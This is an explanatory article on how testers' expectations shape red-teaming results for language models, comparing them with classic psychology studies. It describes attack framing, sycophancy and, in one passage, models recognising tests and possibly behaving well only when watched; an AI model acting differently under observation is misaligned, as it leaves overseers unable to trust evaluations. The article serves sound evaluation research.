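# Tester expectancy effects in the red teaming of language models

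## What tester expectancy means in red teaming

Red teaming a language model means trying to make it show harmful, unsafe or unintended behaviour. Testers usually have an opinion about a model before they start. They may have read the developer's safety claims, or heard from a colleague that the last version was easy to break. Tester expectancy is the influence of such a belief on what the test finds. The idea comes from psychology, where Robert Rosenthal and others began running experiments in the 1960s on how experimenters' expectations affect their results.

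In a hypothetical case, a company asks two people, Ana and Ben, to test the same medical chatbot for dangerous advice. Their manager tells Ana that the chatbot is unsafe and tells Ben that it is robust. Each holds forty conversations with it. Ana reports twelve failures and Ben reports two.

The gap could have arisen at four points. First, Ana and Ben may have chosen different probes. Ana expected trouble, so she may have gone straight to drug interactions and sudden withdrawal from medication, while Ben worked through a range of everyday complaints. Second, they may have worded probes on the same subject differently, with Ben asking a neutral question and Ana writing as a patient who has already decided to stop treatment and wants to hear that this is fine. Third, the model may have responded differently to those wordings, going along with Ana's patient but giving Ben a proper warning. Fourth,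 they may have judged the same answer differently. If the model gave both of them a vague answer that mentioned a doctor only in its last line, Ana may have read it as a failure and Ben as a pass.

In principle one can pull these apart. Let a third person, who does not know who held which conversation, score all eighty by one written rule, and suppose the count comes to nine for Ana and three for Ben. The original gap was ten failures and is now six, so four of them came from the reading. Next, rewrite Ana's questions in Ben's neutral manner, send them to the model again and apply the same rule. Suppose this yields five failures. Another four then came from the wording together with the model's sensitivity to it, since a change of wording does nothing if the model answers both versions alike. The last two came from what Ana chose to ask about, or from chance. (Chance could have moved the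 other figures too: a language model usually picks its words partly at random and can answer one question differently on two occasions.)

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned expectations to human red teamers and compared their findings. There is only evidence about individual steps between a tester's expectations and findings, plus analogies from psychology.

### Who does the testing, and what a session looks like

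The term "red team" comes from the US military, which used it in the 1960s for groups that modelled Soviet behaviour. Computer security adopted it later. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) complained that this definition leaves nearly everything open, including who should take part and what resources they should have.

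*The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) lists several kinds of tester: contracted experts, permanent employees, volunteers, crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay) and ordinary users. Hobbyists need only an account. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reports that developers also bring in staff and outside specialists before a release and publish a digest of the findings in a system card, the document that describes a new model. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own tests and have helped to stage public contests, one with more than a thousand entrants. A tester can also be a program, typically a second language model instructed to attack the first. Human testers are commonly divided into amateurs, who test unpaid or out of curiosity, and professionals, who test as a job or under contract. The two groups tend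 to try different things.

Red-teaming exercises vary widely in length. In the cases covered by Feffer and colleagues' 2024 survey, crowd workers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while expert testing at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted six to seven months before release. A larger review, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), covered 38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods. Most of the human exercises of known size had fewer than a hundred testers, and most of those with a known incentive offered pay or prizes.

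Briefings for human testers usually open with an objective. They may also suggest topics and strategies, and they often list things the tester must not do. The tester then types into a chat window, reads the reply, changes approach and tries again. Zhang and colleagues designed a 45-minute version for a workshop. Participants form groups according to their expertise and are briefly shown how to coax a secret password out of a training system. They then try to get harmful behaviour from a popular chatbot and write a one-page report, imitating the open-ended task that experts receive.

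The briefing creates an expectation, because a tester told to "make the AI behave badly", as in one crowd-work briefing, will reasonably conclude that it can. Some exercises also ask the same person to provoke the replies and judge them, so that person's expectation can affect both the probes and the scores.

### From the tester's belief to the recorded score

An expectancy effect occurs when a tester's expectation changes the tester's conduct in a way that makes the expected response more likely. Ana's choice of subjects and her leading wording both qualify if they make the model fail more often. She need not be acting in bad faith or even know she is doing it.

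The closest experiment to date used a program in Ana's place. Feffer and colleagues rewrote five real briefings into 45 versions, gave each version to the same attacking model, and ran 22,500 attacks on five target models. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the briefing named only a broad area of harm, compared with 16.1% when it named a narrower sub-area. Briefings with worked examples had a success rate of 21.7%, against 14.4% for those without, but this comparison is less reliable because the examples were tied to particular source briefings. So changing what an attacker is told can change what it finds, even when the attacker and targets stay the same, which is one step in an expectancy effect. The experimenters varied the harm requested and how the text was constructed, but not any forecast of whether the target was weak or strong, so the result is not itself an expectancy effect.

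A tester's belief can reach the model only if it leaves some trace in the model's input. A cue is anything in the tester's text or the test setting that signals an expected answer, an identity or a purpose. Language models respond to such cues, most famously through sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, or adapt to, the views a user appears to hold. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured sycophancy by giving six models the same content with opposite suggestions and recording how far the answers moved. They found more sycophancy when the wording expressed a firmer commitment to a view. Larger models are not necessarily less sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes early work in which they repeated a user's preferred answer more often than smaller models did.

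Models do not necessarily give testers what they expect, because sycophancy follows the view expressed in the prompt. Ana's prompt presents a patient who wants reassurance and doesn't reveal her own opinion of the model. A strong expectation can even lead to the opposite result. A tester who is certain that a model will help with the worst request may ask for it outright and, as a result, find no failures to report. In simulations by Feffer and colleagues, attacks concerning physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, when the briefing named the harm broadly, but only about 5% of the time when it was more specific. They suggest that explicitly mentioning a severe harm triggers refusals.

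Some cues come from the test rather than from the person running it. Demand characteristics are features of a test that let the subject infer what the tester is looking for. The psychiatrist Martin Orne introduced the term, and *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) applied it to rumours about the study, the laboratory, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, students who take the same test before and after a treatment can tell that a change is expected. Orne thought that volunteers generally want the study to succeed and behave accordingly, though he also suspected that very obvious hints push them towards the opposite behaviour. The definition requires only that the subject can infer the test's purpose, whether or not a language model has anything like the volunteer's motive. A contrived scenario can reveal that purpose even when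 a tester with no expectations runs it from someone else's script.

A related idea is test awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or measured internally, that it is probably being tested. A model can have this without any idea which answer the tester hopes for. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models a mixture of records from tests and from real use and asked which was which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six open-weight models could tell test prompts from ordinary ones, which is separate from whether a model mentions a test in its output.

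It is harder to say how a model's awareness of being tested affects the result. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences. Awareness may also have little effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are in a test, this has little effect on their behaviour. High recognition scores alone are therefore weak evidence that a particular red-team result is wrong.

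Observer bias arises after the model has answered, when an expectation changes how someone reads or scores the response. Disagreement between scorers gives an idea of how much room there is for this bias. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automatic scorers, all drawn from published red-teaming studies, over identical outputs. On 520 responses from Llama-3, one scorer counted 1.9% as successful attacks and another 7.7%, while a human annotator counted 5.0%. Across two models and 1,040 responses, all eight scorers agreed on 928. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 responses that the annotator had marked as harmful.

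These scorers had no expectations. They differed because they applied different criteria and sometimes made plain errors, such as flagging a refusal that mentioned a bomb. But the pattern of their disagreements suggests that a human reader's expectations would have the most influence on cases that are hard to judge, which included most of the harmful responses in this sample.

### Finding a failure and estimating how common it is

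Whether tester expectancy undermines a red-team result depends on what the result is meant to establish. It may be an existence finding, which is evidence that a model can be made to show a behaviour at least once, or a propensity estimate, which is a claim about how often the model shows the behaviour under stated conditions.

Red teaming developed around existence findings, but its results are increasingly reported as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge (a person or a program) scores as having produced the targeted behaviour. Ana's rate is 12/40, or 30%, and Ben's is 5%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such a rate is only an estimate of an underlying probability, which has no definite meaning until someone specifies which attacks are in question, under what conditions, and what counts as success. Kaur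 (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, similarly argues that an observed harm rate depends on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling method. A change in any of the last four alters the rate even though the model is the same. Tester expectancy affects the procedure, the sampling and sometimes the scoring.

For an existence finding, Ana's suspicion is mostly an advantage, because it leads her to test where the model is likely to be weak. If she finds a conversation in which the chatbot tells a patient to stop a vital drug, and others can reproduce it, her reasons for looking there are irrelevant. Kaur puts the strength of such a finding at 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure reports a failure that is not real. If ε is 5%, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of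 the behaviour by twenty. Observer bias can still weaken the finding, because an over-eager reader raises ε, but a biased choice of subject does not raise it.

The same suspicion makes a propensity estimate unreliable. Ana's 30% comes from questions that a worried tester thought most likely to succeed, and patients don't choose their questions that way. Ordinary working habits also distort the estimate. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* notes that exercises tend to end as soon as harmful content appears, and a count that stops at the first success partly measures the tester's persistence. The 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues reports that in one crowd exercise, which produced 38,961 attacks, some workers with limited time kept returning to a single area of risk because harmful replies were easy to get there.

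Ben's position is worse than it looks, and would be so even if he had found nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a failure to identify risks does not imply that the risks are low, and Kaur shows how to calculate what a clean result is worth. Compare two hypotheses, that the model fails at a rate *p* and that it fails at half that rate. If *n* roughly independent attempts produce no failures, the odds in favour of the higher rate change by the factor

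((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))ⁿ

With 520 attempts and *p* at 1%, the factor is about 0.07, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate. With *p* at 0.1%, it is 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. Forty clean conversations at *p* = 1% would give Ben a factor of 0.82. Even that overstates the evidence if his confidence in the model led him to avoid its weak spots, because his attempts would then have been unlikely to produce a failure under either hypothesis.

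Ana's successes are also limited as evidence. Kaur distinguishes between the chance that a procedure draws harm from an unsafe model and the chance that it draws harm from an acceptably safe one. The outcome is evidence about which kind of model is being tested only if these chances differ. If both are 90%, it doesn't help answer that question. A tester who is sure she will find a failure, and is skilled and stubborn enough to get one from almost any chatbot, can give the company a useful list of things to fix, but she can't tell it whether its model is worse than the one it replaced.

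## What studies of human and animal testers found

### A horse and a chimpanzee

Psychologists have known for more than a century that testers can elicit the answer they expect without meaning to. The classic case is Hans, a horse exhibited in the early 1900s by Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher. Hans answered questions by tapping its hoof, and appeared to add, spell, read the calendar and name musical notes. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people, including a vet and a circus manager, found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation through experiments he described in *Clever Hans*.

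Pfungst began by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. When he held up number cards that nobody present could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. Pfungst alternated the two conditions to rule out the horse's fatigue as the cause of the errors. For arithmetic, von Osten whispered one number into Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right. When the two men repeated each problem knowing the sum, he got 29 of 31.

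Hans was therefore getting the answers from the people around him, and Pfungst next tried to find out how. He fitted Hans with large blinders and had the questioner stand beside the horse. In 56 trials Hans could see the questioner, and he answered 89% correctly. In 35 trials he certainly could not, and he answered two correctly, or 6%. Another 11 trials were doubtful because Hans strained so hard to look round. An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had produced 39 doubtful trials out of 108, and Hans answered correctly in 72% of the doubtful ones. Pfungst pointed out that anyone who counted the doubtful trials as blind ones, as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans did not need to see the questioner.

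The signal was a head movement. After asking a question, people bent slightly forward to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, they jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. Von Osten did not know he was doing this, and onlookers who had not learned what to look for never noticed Pfungst doing it. People who got poor results from Hans made the movement too early, too late or not at all. Hans failed when Pfungst suppressed the movement, and Pfungst could get any number he liked by making it on purpose.

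A similar problem arose in the 1970s, when Herbert Terrace of Columbia University tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. About sixty people looked after Nim over the years, few of them fluent signers. Nim seemed to be combining signs into something like sentences. Terrace and his colleagues then reviewed video recordings of the lessons and reported in 1979 that the teachers had often signed just before Nim did, and that many of Nim's signs repeated theirs. The teachers had been prompting the behaviour they recorded as Nim's own. But Terrace had not led different teachers to expect different things from Nim, so nobody can say how much of the prompting came from their expectations and how much was ordinary teaching. Some critics now compare the episode with research on AI.

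### Rosenthal's experiments

Robert Rosenthal's innovation was to give testers different expectations about subjects that were alike. In the best-known experiment, he and Kermit Fode gave twelve psychology students five laboratory rats each, all of one strain. They told six students that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and the other six that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. The rats described as good at mazes learned better. Rosenthal (1963) reported in *The Experimenter's Hypothesis as Unintended Determinant of Experimental Results* that a second rat study, with Reed Lawson, had the same result.

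The students who believed they had bright rats said that they handled them more, and more gently. Rosenthal suggested, very tentatively, that the students conveyed their expectations to the rats through this handling. All the students wanted their rats to learn quickly so that they could finish the exercise, so wishful thinking is a poor explanation for the difference between the groups. When Rosenthal told one class about the deception, students with "dull" rats were interested to hear how he had fooled the others, but maintained that their own rats really were dull.

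Human subjects were usually asked to rate how successful people looked in photographs of their faces, on a scale from −10 to +10. Rosenthal had picked faces that most people rated near the middle. Half the experimenters (again mostly students) expected average ratings of about +5, and half expected −5. All of them read the same instructions aloud. Across three such studies, 30 experimenters tested about 375 people. In each study, every experimenter who expected high ratings obtained a higher average than any who expected low ones.

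All the experimenters read the same words to their subjects, so Rosenthal first guessed that they conveyed their expectations by rewarding the "right" ratings with a nod or a smile. That would make the bias grow from photo to photo, but it was already present on the first photo and if anything shrank afterwards. The influence must therefore have begun while the experimenter was greeting, seating and instructing the subject. Fode tested the effects of sight and speech separately by having some experimenters sit behind a screen and others stay silent. He concluded that tone of voice was probably enough to transmit the bias, and that being visible greatly strengthened it.

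Early results also influenced later ones. Rosenthal's team had accomplices pose as the first two subjects and give some experimenters the ratings they expected and others the opposite. Experimenters who first received the ratings they expected went on to get more of them from real subjects. A red teamer whose first two attempts succeed is in a similar position.

Two other findings complicate efforts to prevent expectancy effects. Experimenters who felt that someone was bribing them to get a particular result tended to get the opposite, perhaps because they overcorrected in trying to be fair. Keeping data collectors unaware of the expected result also did not always prevent bias. In one study, fourteen experimenters tested subjects themselves and then trained two assistants each, without telling them what ratings to expect. The assistants' results still leaned the same way as those of the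 experimenters who trained them, with a correlation of .67 between the two sets of biases.

### Barber and Silver's critique, and the 345 studies

In 1968 the psychologists T. X. Barber and M. J. Silver reviewed this research and argued that the effect was much harder to produce than Rosenthal implied. Many of the studies had found no statistically significant effect, or had found one only in comparisons chosen after the results were in. Where a difference appeared, it was often unclear whether the subjects had behaved differently, because a student who expected high ratings might have misheard, misrecorded or invented some. Barber and Silver also distinguished the investigator, who designs a study and has a stake in its hypothesis, from the person who only collects the data. Rosenthal's students were data collectors, so they might not have behaved as a scientist would when testing a favourite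 theory.

Barber's group tried five times to reproduce the effect and failed. Rosenthal replied that one study can reach statistical significance and another miss it when the difference between them is due only to chance (Holtz, 2021, *From Experimenter Bias Effects To the Open Science Movement*). He began to pool the results of many studies, an approach later called meta-analysis, instead of counting successes and failures.

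Recording errors are harder for Rosenthal to dismiss. He had checked the students' arithmetic and found few mistakes, but the more biased experimenters made more and larger ones in favour of what they expected. The cheating he detected mostly worked against the effect, as when students prodded a rat they thought was dull. These checks make it unlikely that bad records explain the whole effect, but they do not show that all the rest came from experimenters influencing their subjects.

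Rosenthal and Rubin (1978), in *Interpersonal expectancy effects*, combined 345 experiments from eight areas, including animal learning, inkblot tests, reaction times and everyday situations. Harris and Rosenthal, in *Interpersonal Expectancy Effects and Human Performance Research*, report that the average effect was equivalent to a correlation of *r* = .33, and that the probability of such results if there were no effect was below one in ten million.

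A correlation of .33 is hard to picture, and squaring it, to get the 11% of variance "explained", makes it sound trivial. Rosenthal and Rubin later proposed a translation called the binomial effect size display. It imagines two groups of equal size and an outcome that half of all the subjects achieve, and splits the success rates evenly around 50%:

50% ± (*r* / 2) × 100

An effect of *r* = .33 corresponds to a success rate of 66.5% among subjects whose tester expected success and 33.5% among an equal number whose tester expected failure.

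The display can mislead because nobody counted those successes. Most of the original outcomes were scores, not passes and failures. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and everything above the overall median counts as a success, a correlation of .33 produces about 64% against 36%, a somewhat smaller gap than the display suggests. A bigger problem for red teaming is that the display fixes the overall success rate at 50%, while the behaviour of interest is often rare. Its split of two thirds against one third therefore cannot be used to forecast the results of a red-team exercise. Suppose two testers each hold half the conversations, and the model fails in 10% of them overall. A correlation of .33 would then mean a failure rate of about 20% for one tester and almost zero for the other. If the model fails in 5% of conversations, the correlation is only .23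 even when every failure goes to one tester.

The average also covers experiments that induced expectations in very different ways and measured very different things. A very small p-value shows that the effect is not zero everywhere, but not how large it would be in a new setting. The most disputed experiments, on children's intelligence, found much smaller effects.

### The Pygmalion dispute

In 1968 Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published *Pygmalion in the Classroom*, which reported an experiment at an elementary school they called Oak School. They gave the children an ordinary IQ test under an impressive false name and told the teachers that it could identify pupils about to bloom intellectually. They picked the "bloomers", a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later the bloomers had gained nearly 4 points more in total IQ than the other children, and 7 points more in reasoning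 IQ. The gains came mainly from the first and second grades.

In a review quoted by a 1971 column from the Shanker Institute, *false research vs public schools*, the measurement expert Robert Thorndike called the study "so defective that one can only regret" its publication. He argued that the test could not measure what the study required. Young children's scores on a paper test depend heavily on whether they try the questions, and in one ordinary class the average reasoning score was in the range of intellectual disability, which he thought impossible. "When the clock strikes 14, we throw away the clock," he wrote, according to Wikipedia's article on *Pygmalion in the Classroom*. He also noted that the teachers had given the final test themselves, so they could have coached the children they expected to do well.

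Rosenthal answered that a faulty first test would not undo the later gain. He is partly right, because he and Jacobson chose the bloomers at random. A bad test should therefore have been equally bad for both groups, which on its own makes a real difference harder to see but does not create a false one. But random choice gives little protection when a few extreme scores can move a group's average, and the critics said this had happened. The psychologist Lee Jussim, drawing on reanalyses by Richard Snow, writes in *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy* that the whole effect depended on bizarre outliers and on IQ scores outside the test's proper range. Random choice also doesn't help if the teachers coached the bloomers during the test.

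*Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ* (Raudenbush, 1984) combined the results of 18 experiments. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, or less than 2 points on an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15. Five of the studies reached statistical significance and none showed significant harm. When Raudenbush gave larger studies more weight in the overall test, it no longer showed evidence of an effect.

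Raudenbush suspected that this average combined experiments that had changed the teachers' expectations with experiments that had not. A teacher who has taught a child for five months has her own reasons for judging the child bright or slow, and may ignore a researcher's test score. He therefore sorted the experiments by how long the teachers had known their pupils before receiving the false information.

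| Weeks teachers had already known the pupils | Experiments | Average effect on IQ, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 |
| More than 2 | 8 | −0.04 |

Prior contact accounted for more than half of the variation between the studies. In one of the late-starting experiments, 61% of the teachers said afterwards that they had not expected the children to improve because of the test information. Raudenbush interpreted this pattern cautiously because nobody had assigned experiments to early or late starts, and researchers who started early also tended to try harder to convince the teachers. In one early-starting study, the principal met teachers individually to stress the importance of the falsified IQ results.

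The same data bear on Thorndike's suspicion of coaching. Among the early-starting experiments, the effect was 0.34 when the person giving the IQ test knew which children had the favourable label and 0.21 when that person did not, and both were significantly above zero. However, an experiment by Robert Pellegrini and Robert Hicks deliberately varied whether the testers knew the labels, and found an effect only when they did. Raudenbush admitted that this design was better for settling the question than comparing different studies. So the testers may well have produced part of the effect on IQ.

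Most later reviewers have settled on a modest effect. Jussim describes classroom expectancy effects in *Teacher Expectations* as real but "weak, fragile, and fleeting". Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, found it still unclear whether teachers' expectations change intelligence at all. They add that the expectations may predict how children do mainly because they are accurate. Likewise, if red teamers who distrust a model find more failures in it than those who trust it, some of them may have been right about the model, or may have tested a worse one. Only an experiment that assigns testers their expectations, as Rosenthal's did, can separate these explanations from an expectancy effect.

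If the findings on prior contact also apply to red teaming, a briefing will influence a newly hired contractor more than someone who has used the model every day for months. This is a guess by analogy, and regular use also gives testers expectations about the model.

### Walking speed and stopwatches

A later dispute gave an unusually direct answer to Barber and Silver's question of whether a tester's expectations change the subject or only the recorded results. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences containing words about old age. *Behavioral Priming* (Doyen, Klein and colleagues, 2012) describes a repeat of the experiment with 120 students. Hidden infrared sensors replaced the stopwatch, and the experimenters did not know who had seen which words. The two groups walked at practically the same speed, taking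 6.27 and 6.39 seconds.

For their next experiment, they recruited ten experimenters and tried to shape their expectations. In an hour-long briefing, half heard that the old-age words would slow people down, and half that the words would speed people up. Each experimenter first tested an accomplice, who posed as a participant and behaved as predicted. The experimenters then tested fifty real participants, this time knowing who had seen the old-age words. They had been told that the sensors were unreliable, so they timed the walks by hand while the sensors kept recording. The experiment resembles a design Rosenthal had recommended, in which the treatment and the expectation vary separately.

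When experimenters expected participants to be slow, the sensors recorded 6.95 seconds after the old-age words and 6.52 after neutral ones. When experimenters expected speed, the sensors recorded almost no difference, with 6.07 seconds after the old-age words and 6.01 after neutral ones. But on their own stopwatches, these experimenters recorded 5.80 seconds for the old-age group and 6.43 for the other, as if the old-age words had made people more than half a second faster, which they had not. In the terms of the Ana and Ben example, the sensor readings for the "slow" experimenters show an expectancy effect, and the stopwatch readings for the "fast" ones show observer bias.

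The result shouldn't carry too much weight, because each of the ten experimenters tested only five people and Doyen and colleagues analysed the fifty participants as if they were independent. They had checked for clustering by experimenter and detected none, but a check on so few people could easily miss it. They also did not find out what the experimenters did differently, although they suspected a slower manner that participants picked up. When experimenters expected people to hurry after reading about old age, the people did not hurry, so an expectation alone was not enough. The experiment does clearly show how easily a careful researcher with only a stopwatch could have reported a false effect.

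### Detection dogs and their handlers

A dog handler resembles a red teamer in some ways. The handler decides where to search and for how long, watches for a response, then judges whether there was one and announces the result. Handlers interviewed for *Insights from the field* said that a dog's response can be subtle or ambiguous and that they use their experience with the particular dog to interpret it.

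*Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) tested 18 dog-handler teams trained to find drugs or explosives. Each team made eight short searches, and none of the search areas contained a target scent, so every alert was wrong. In half the searches, the handlers falsely believed that a paper marker showed where the scent was. Some areas contained hidden food or a toy to attract the dog.

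In the study by Lit and colleagues, handlers reported 225 false alerts in all, and the average number did not differ between conditions. Fewer searches passed without a false alert when there was a paper marker, and within the marked areas handlers reported more alerts at the paper than elsewhere. The paper influenced the location of alerts more than the food and toys did. People often summarise the result as more false alerts where handlers expected a scent, which is broader than what the study found.

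The study by Lit and colleagues cannot show that dogs are sensitive to social cues, though they may be. UC Davis Health (2011), the researchers' own institution, presented it as evidence that they are. The researchers counted the alerts that handlers called, so their record does not distinguish between two kinds of handler influence. A handler might change the dog's behaviour by leaning towards the marker and drawing the dog after him, or he might leave its behaviour unchanged but call an alert when he sees it pause there.

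DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, filmed the dogs of 20 professional teams and 39 teams that do scent detection as a sport. Each team searched three areas, with one target in each of the first two and none in the third. About half the handlers were told that there were exactly two targets and one empty area, and the rest were told only that there would be three searches. In the empty area, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams gave false alerts. Handlers who knew that one area was empty called about as many false alerts as those who did not.

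The instructions do not seem to have changed handlers' beliefs, which may explain why the study did not reproduce the effect of those beliefs. When DeChant and colleagues asked handlers afterwards whether they had expected a target in the third area, the two groups gave much the same answers (*p* = .82). One reason may be that many teams had missed a target earlier. Half the professionals missed the one in the first area, and a handler who knows there are two targets and has found only one has good reason to expect another. Of the eight sport handlers who had found both targets and knew that the last area was empty, two still called a false alert there.

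The information changed how the sport teams searched. Handlers who had not heard about the empty room spent 69 seconds longer in it, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often. The professional teams showed no clear difference, but with ten teams in each group, the study could have detected only a large one. DeChant and colleagues think that handlers may have misremembered their expectations or preferred not to admit them. If so, the two groups did differ in what they believed, which makes the null result on false alerts more informative.

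The two studies do not contradict each other. Lit and colleagues led handlers to believe, falsely, that a target was in an exact spot, which is like telling a red teamer that a model gives dangerous answers about one particular drug. DeChant and colleagues told some handlers the correct number of targets, which is like telling a red teamer that the model has two known faults without saying where they are.

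Instructions may have failed to create the intended expectations in other studies too. Rosenthal doubted that the experimenters in an early study that found no expectancy effect had taken in what they were supposed to expect, and Raudenbush's late-starting classroom experiments are a third example. Failed instructions are often a reasonable explanation, but anyone can use them to dismiss any negative result. An experiment on red teamers would therefore need to measure their expectations after the briefing and before the first probe, and its designers would need to say beforehand how large a change they required.

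### Which influences can pass through typed text

Horses, rats, dogs and schoolchildren are in the same room as the tester, but a language model usually receives only text, so much of what Pfungst and Rosenthal described has no direct counterpart. Four factors that Rosenthal proposed in 1973 to explain how teachers convey their expectations can help identify what still applies. Climate is the warmth of the teacher's manner. Feedback is how the teacher reacts to what the pupil says or does. Input is how much material the teacher presents and how difficult it is. Output is how much opportunity the pupil gets to respond.

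Harris and Rosenthal add that, for each route, the expectation must change what the tester does, and that change must alter what the subject does. Teachers may smile more at pupils they think are clever, but the smiling matters only if it helps the pupils learn. Likewise, Ana's leading wording matters only if it changes the responses she gets.

Text carries input completely, because the tester chooses the subject, background details and difficulty of the request. Ana's decision to ask about drug interactions is an example of input. Text also carries output, because the tester decides whether to ask again after a refusal, request a fuller answer or give up. After one polite refusal, a tester who expects the model to keep refusing may stop, while one who expects it to comply may try six more times.

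Feedback from testers usually has a shorter effect on a language model than it had on Clever Hans, the horse who spent years being rewarded with carrots for stopping at the right moment. A tester can tell a model that an answer was helpful or missed the point, and the model can use this in its next reply. The effect normally doesn't carry over to a separate conversation, unless the system stores memories or the tester uses what they learned in the next probe.

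Climate loses the most. Text can be friendly, hostile or impatient, but it has no tone of voice, posture or jerk of the head. Those were exactly the channels at work in the photo-rating experiments, where every experimenter read the same words and the bias had to travel in the manner of delivery. Typed testing turns this around, since the manner disappears and the wording is free to vary. Had Rosenthal's students sent their fixed instructions to the raters as typed messages, and had a machine collected the ratings, it is hard to see how any expectation could have reached the subjects. Fode's screen and silence don't settle the matter, because each removed one channel and left the other open. (Models that accept speech or video bring some of the lost channels back.)

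Cues are easier to study in text-only tests than in any of these earlier studies. Rosenthal filmed 28 experimenters with sound to try to find out what they were signalling, and Pfungst needed practice to see a movement that other observers missed. In a text-only test, a complete log of the model's input contains every cue that could have influenced it, including any hidden instructions from the developer. An experimenter can also change one phrase and run the conversation again.

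## How a tester's beliefs determine what gets tried

Even a complete log of a red-team exercise omits the questions that testers rejected or never thought of. A chatbot accepts almost any question, and a tester may have time for only a few dozen conversations, so nearly everything goes untried. Testers guess where the model is weak and try a few probes there. If the replies look promising, they keep going. If not, they move on or stop. These choices can let a tester's expectations shape the findings even if cues from the tester don't affect the model's replies and the scoring is perfect.

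### The positive test strategy

In the best-known experiment on how people look for evidence, described in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule. He asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and after each set he told them whether it fitted. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. Six students got it right at the first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule.

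The rule was that the numbers increase. Most students guessed something narrower, such as numbers that go up in twos. A student who guesses this and tries 6, 8, 10 and then 20, 22, 24 will hear "yes" every time, and could continue forever without discovering that 1, 2, 50 also fits. The students who were wrong had tried 3.7 sets on average, mostly ones that agreed with their guess, while those who were right had tried eight. In 18 of the 22 wrong cases, the student's reason for choosing the first set became at least part of the rule they announced.

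Wason thought the students were looking for confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, preferred a more neutral term, the positive test strategy, which means mostly examining cases where one expects to find the property of interest. People who do this may be willing to be proved wrong. Whether the strategy misleads them depends on how their guess compares with the truth. Suppose a red teamer suspects that a model gives dangerous advice about sedatives, when in fact it does so about all prescription drugs. Questions about sedatives will never reveal that her guess is too narrow. But if she suspects that the problem affects all prescription drugs and it affects only sedatives, she will soon discover her mistake by asking about a range of drugs.

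Suppose a medical chatbot handles everyday complaints safely but gives dangerous advice in 20% of conversations about drug interactions, children's doses and medicines in pregnancy, where the risk depends on the patient. Two testers, Carla and Dan, have forty conversations each. Carla suspects drug interactions, so she spends thirty conversations on them and ten on everyday complaints for comparison. Dan suspects children's doses and does the same with those.

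On average each will find six failures, all in the suspected subject and none in the comparison. Both will report a failure rate of 15%, and both will feel that the comparison has confirmed their guess. But they will have found entirely different failures, and neither will have asked about pregnancy. If Carla had divided her forty conversations equally among the four subjects, she would still have found six failures on average, two in each weak area, and might have noticed what they had in common. (Concentrating gains her nothing here because the three areas are equally weak. If drug interactions were much the worst, it would raise her count.)

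A tester's guess about where a model will fail also affects how soon she gives up on a subject. If she suspects drug interactions, she might drop children's doses after five safe answers but drug interactions only after twenty. If the model fails on 20% of questions in each subject, she would wrongly clear children's doses 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and drug interactions about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰).

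Programs that act as testers may search in a similar way. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of Wason's task to eleven language models, counting twice the three that ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models mostly proposed numbers that fitted their current guess, and those that did so less tended to find the rule more often. For the six that reasoned before answering, instructions borrowed from research on people raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. One instruction was to propose a set opposite to the last one in some respect. Another was to work out two rules at once, one for the sets that fitted and one for those that didn't. This second instruction made three of the five models without step-by-step reasoning do worse. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and finding a number rule is only an analogy for attacking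 a chatbot.

### Where testers get their guesses

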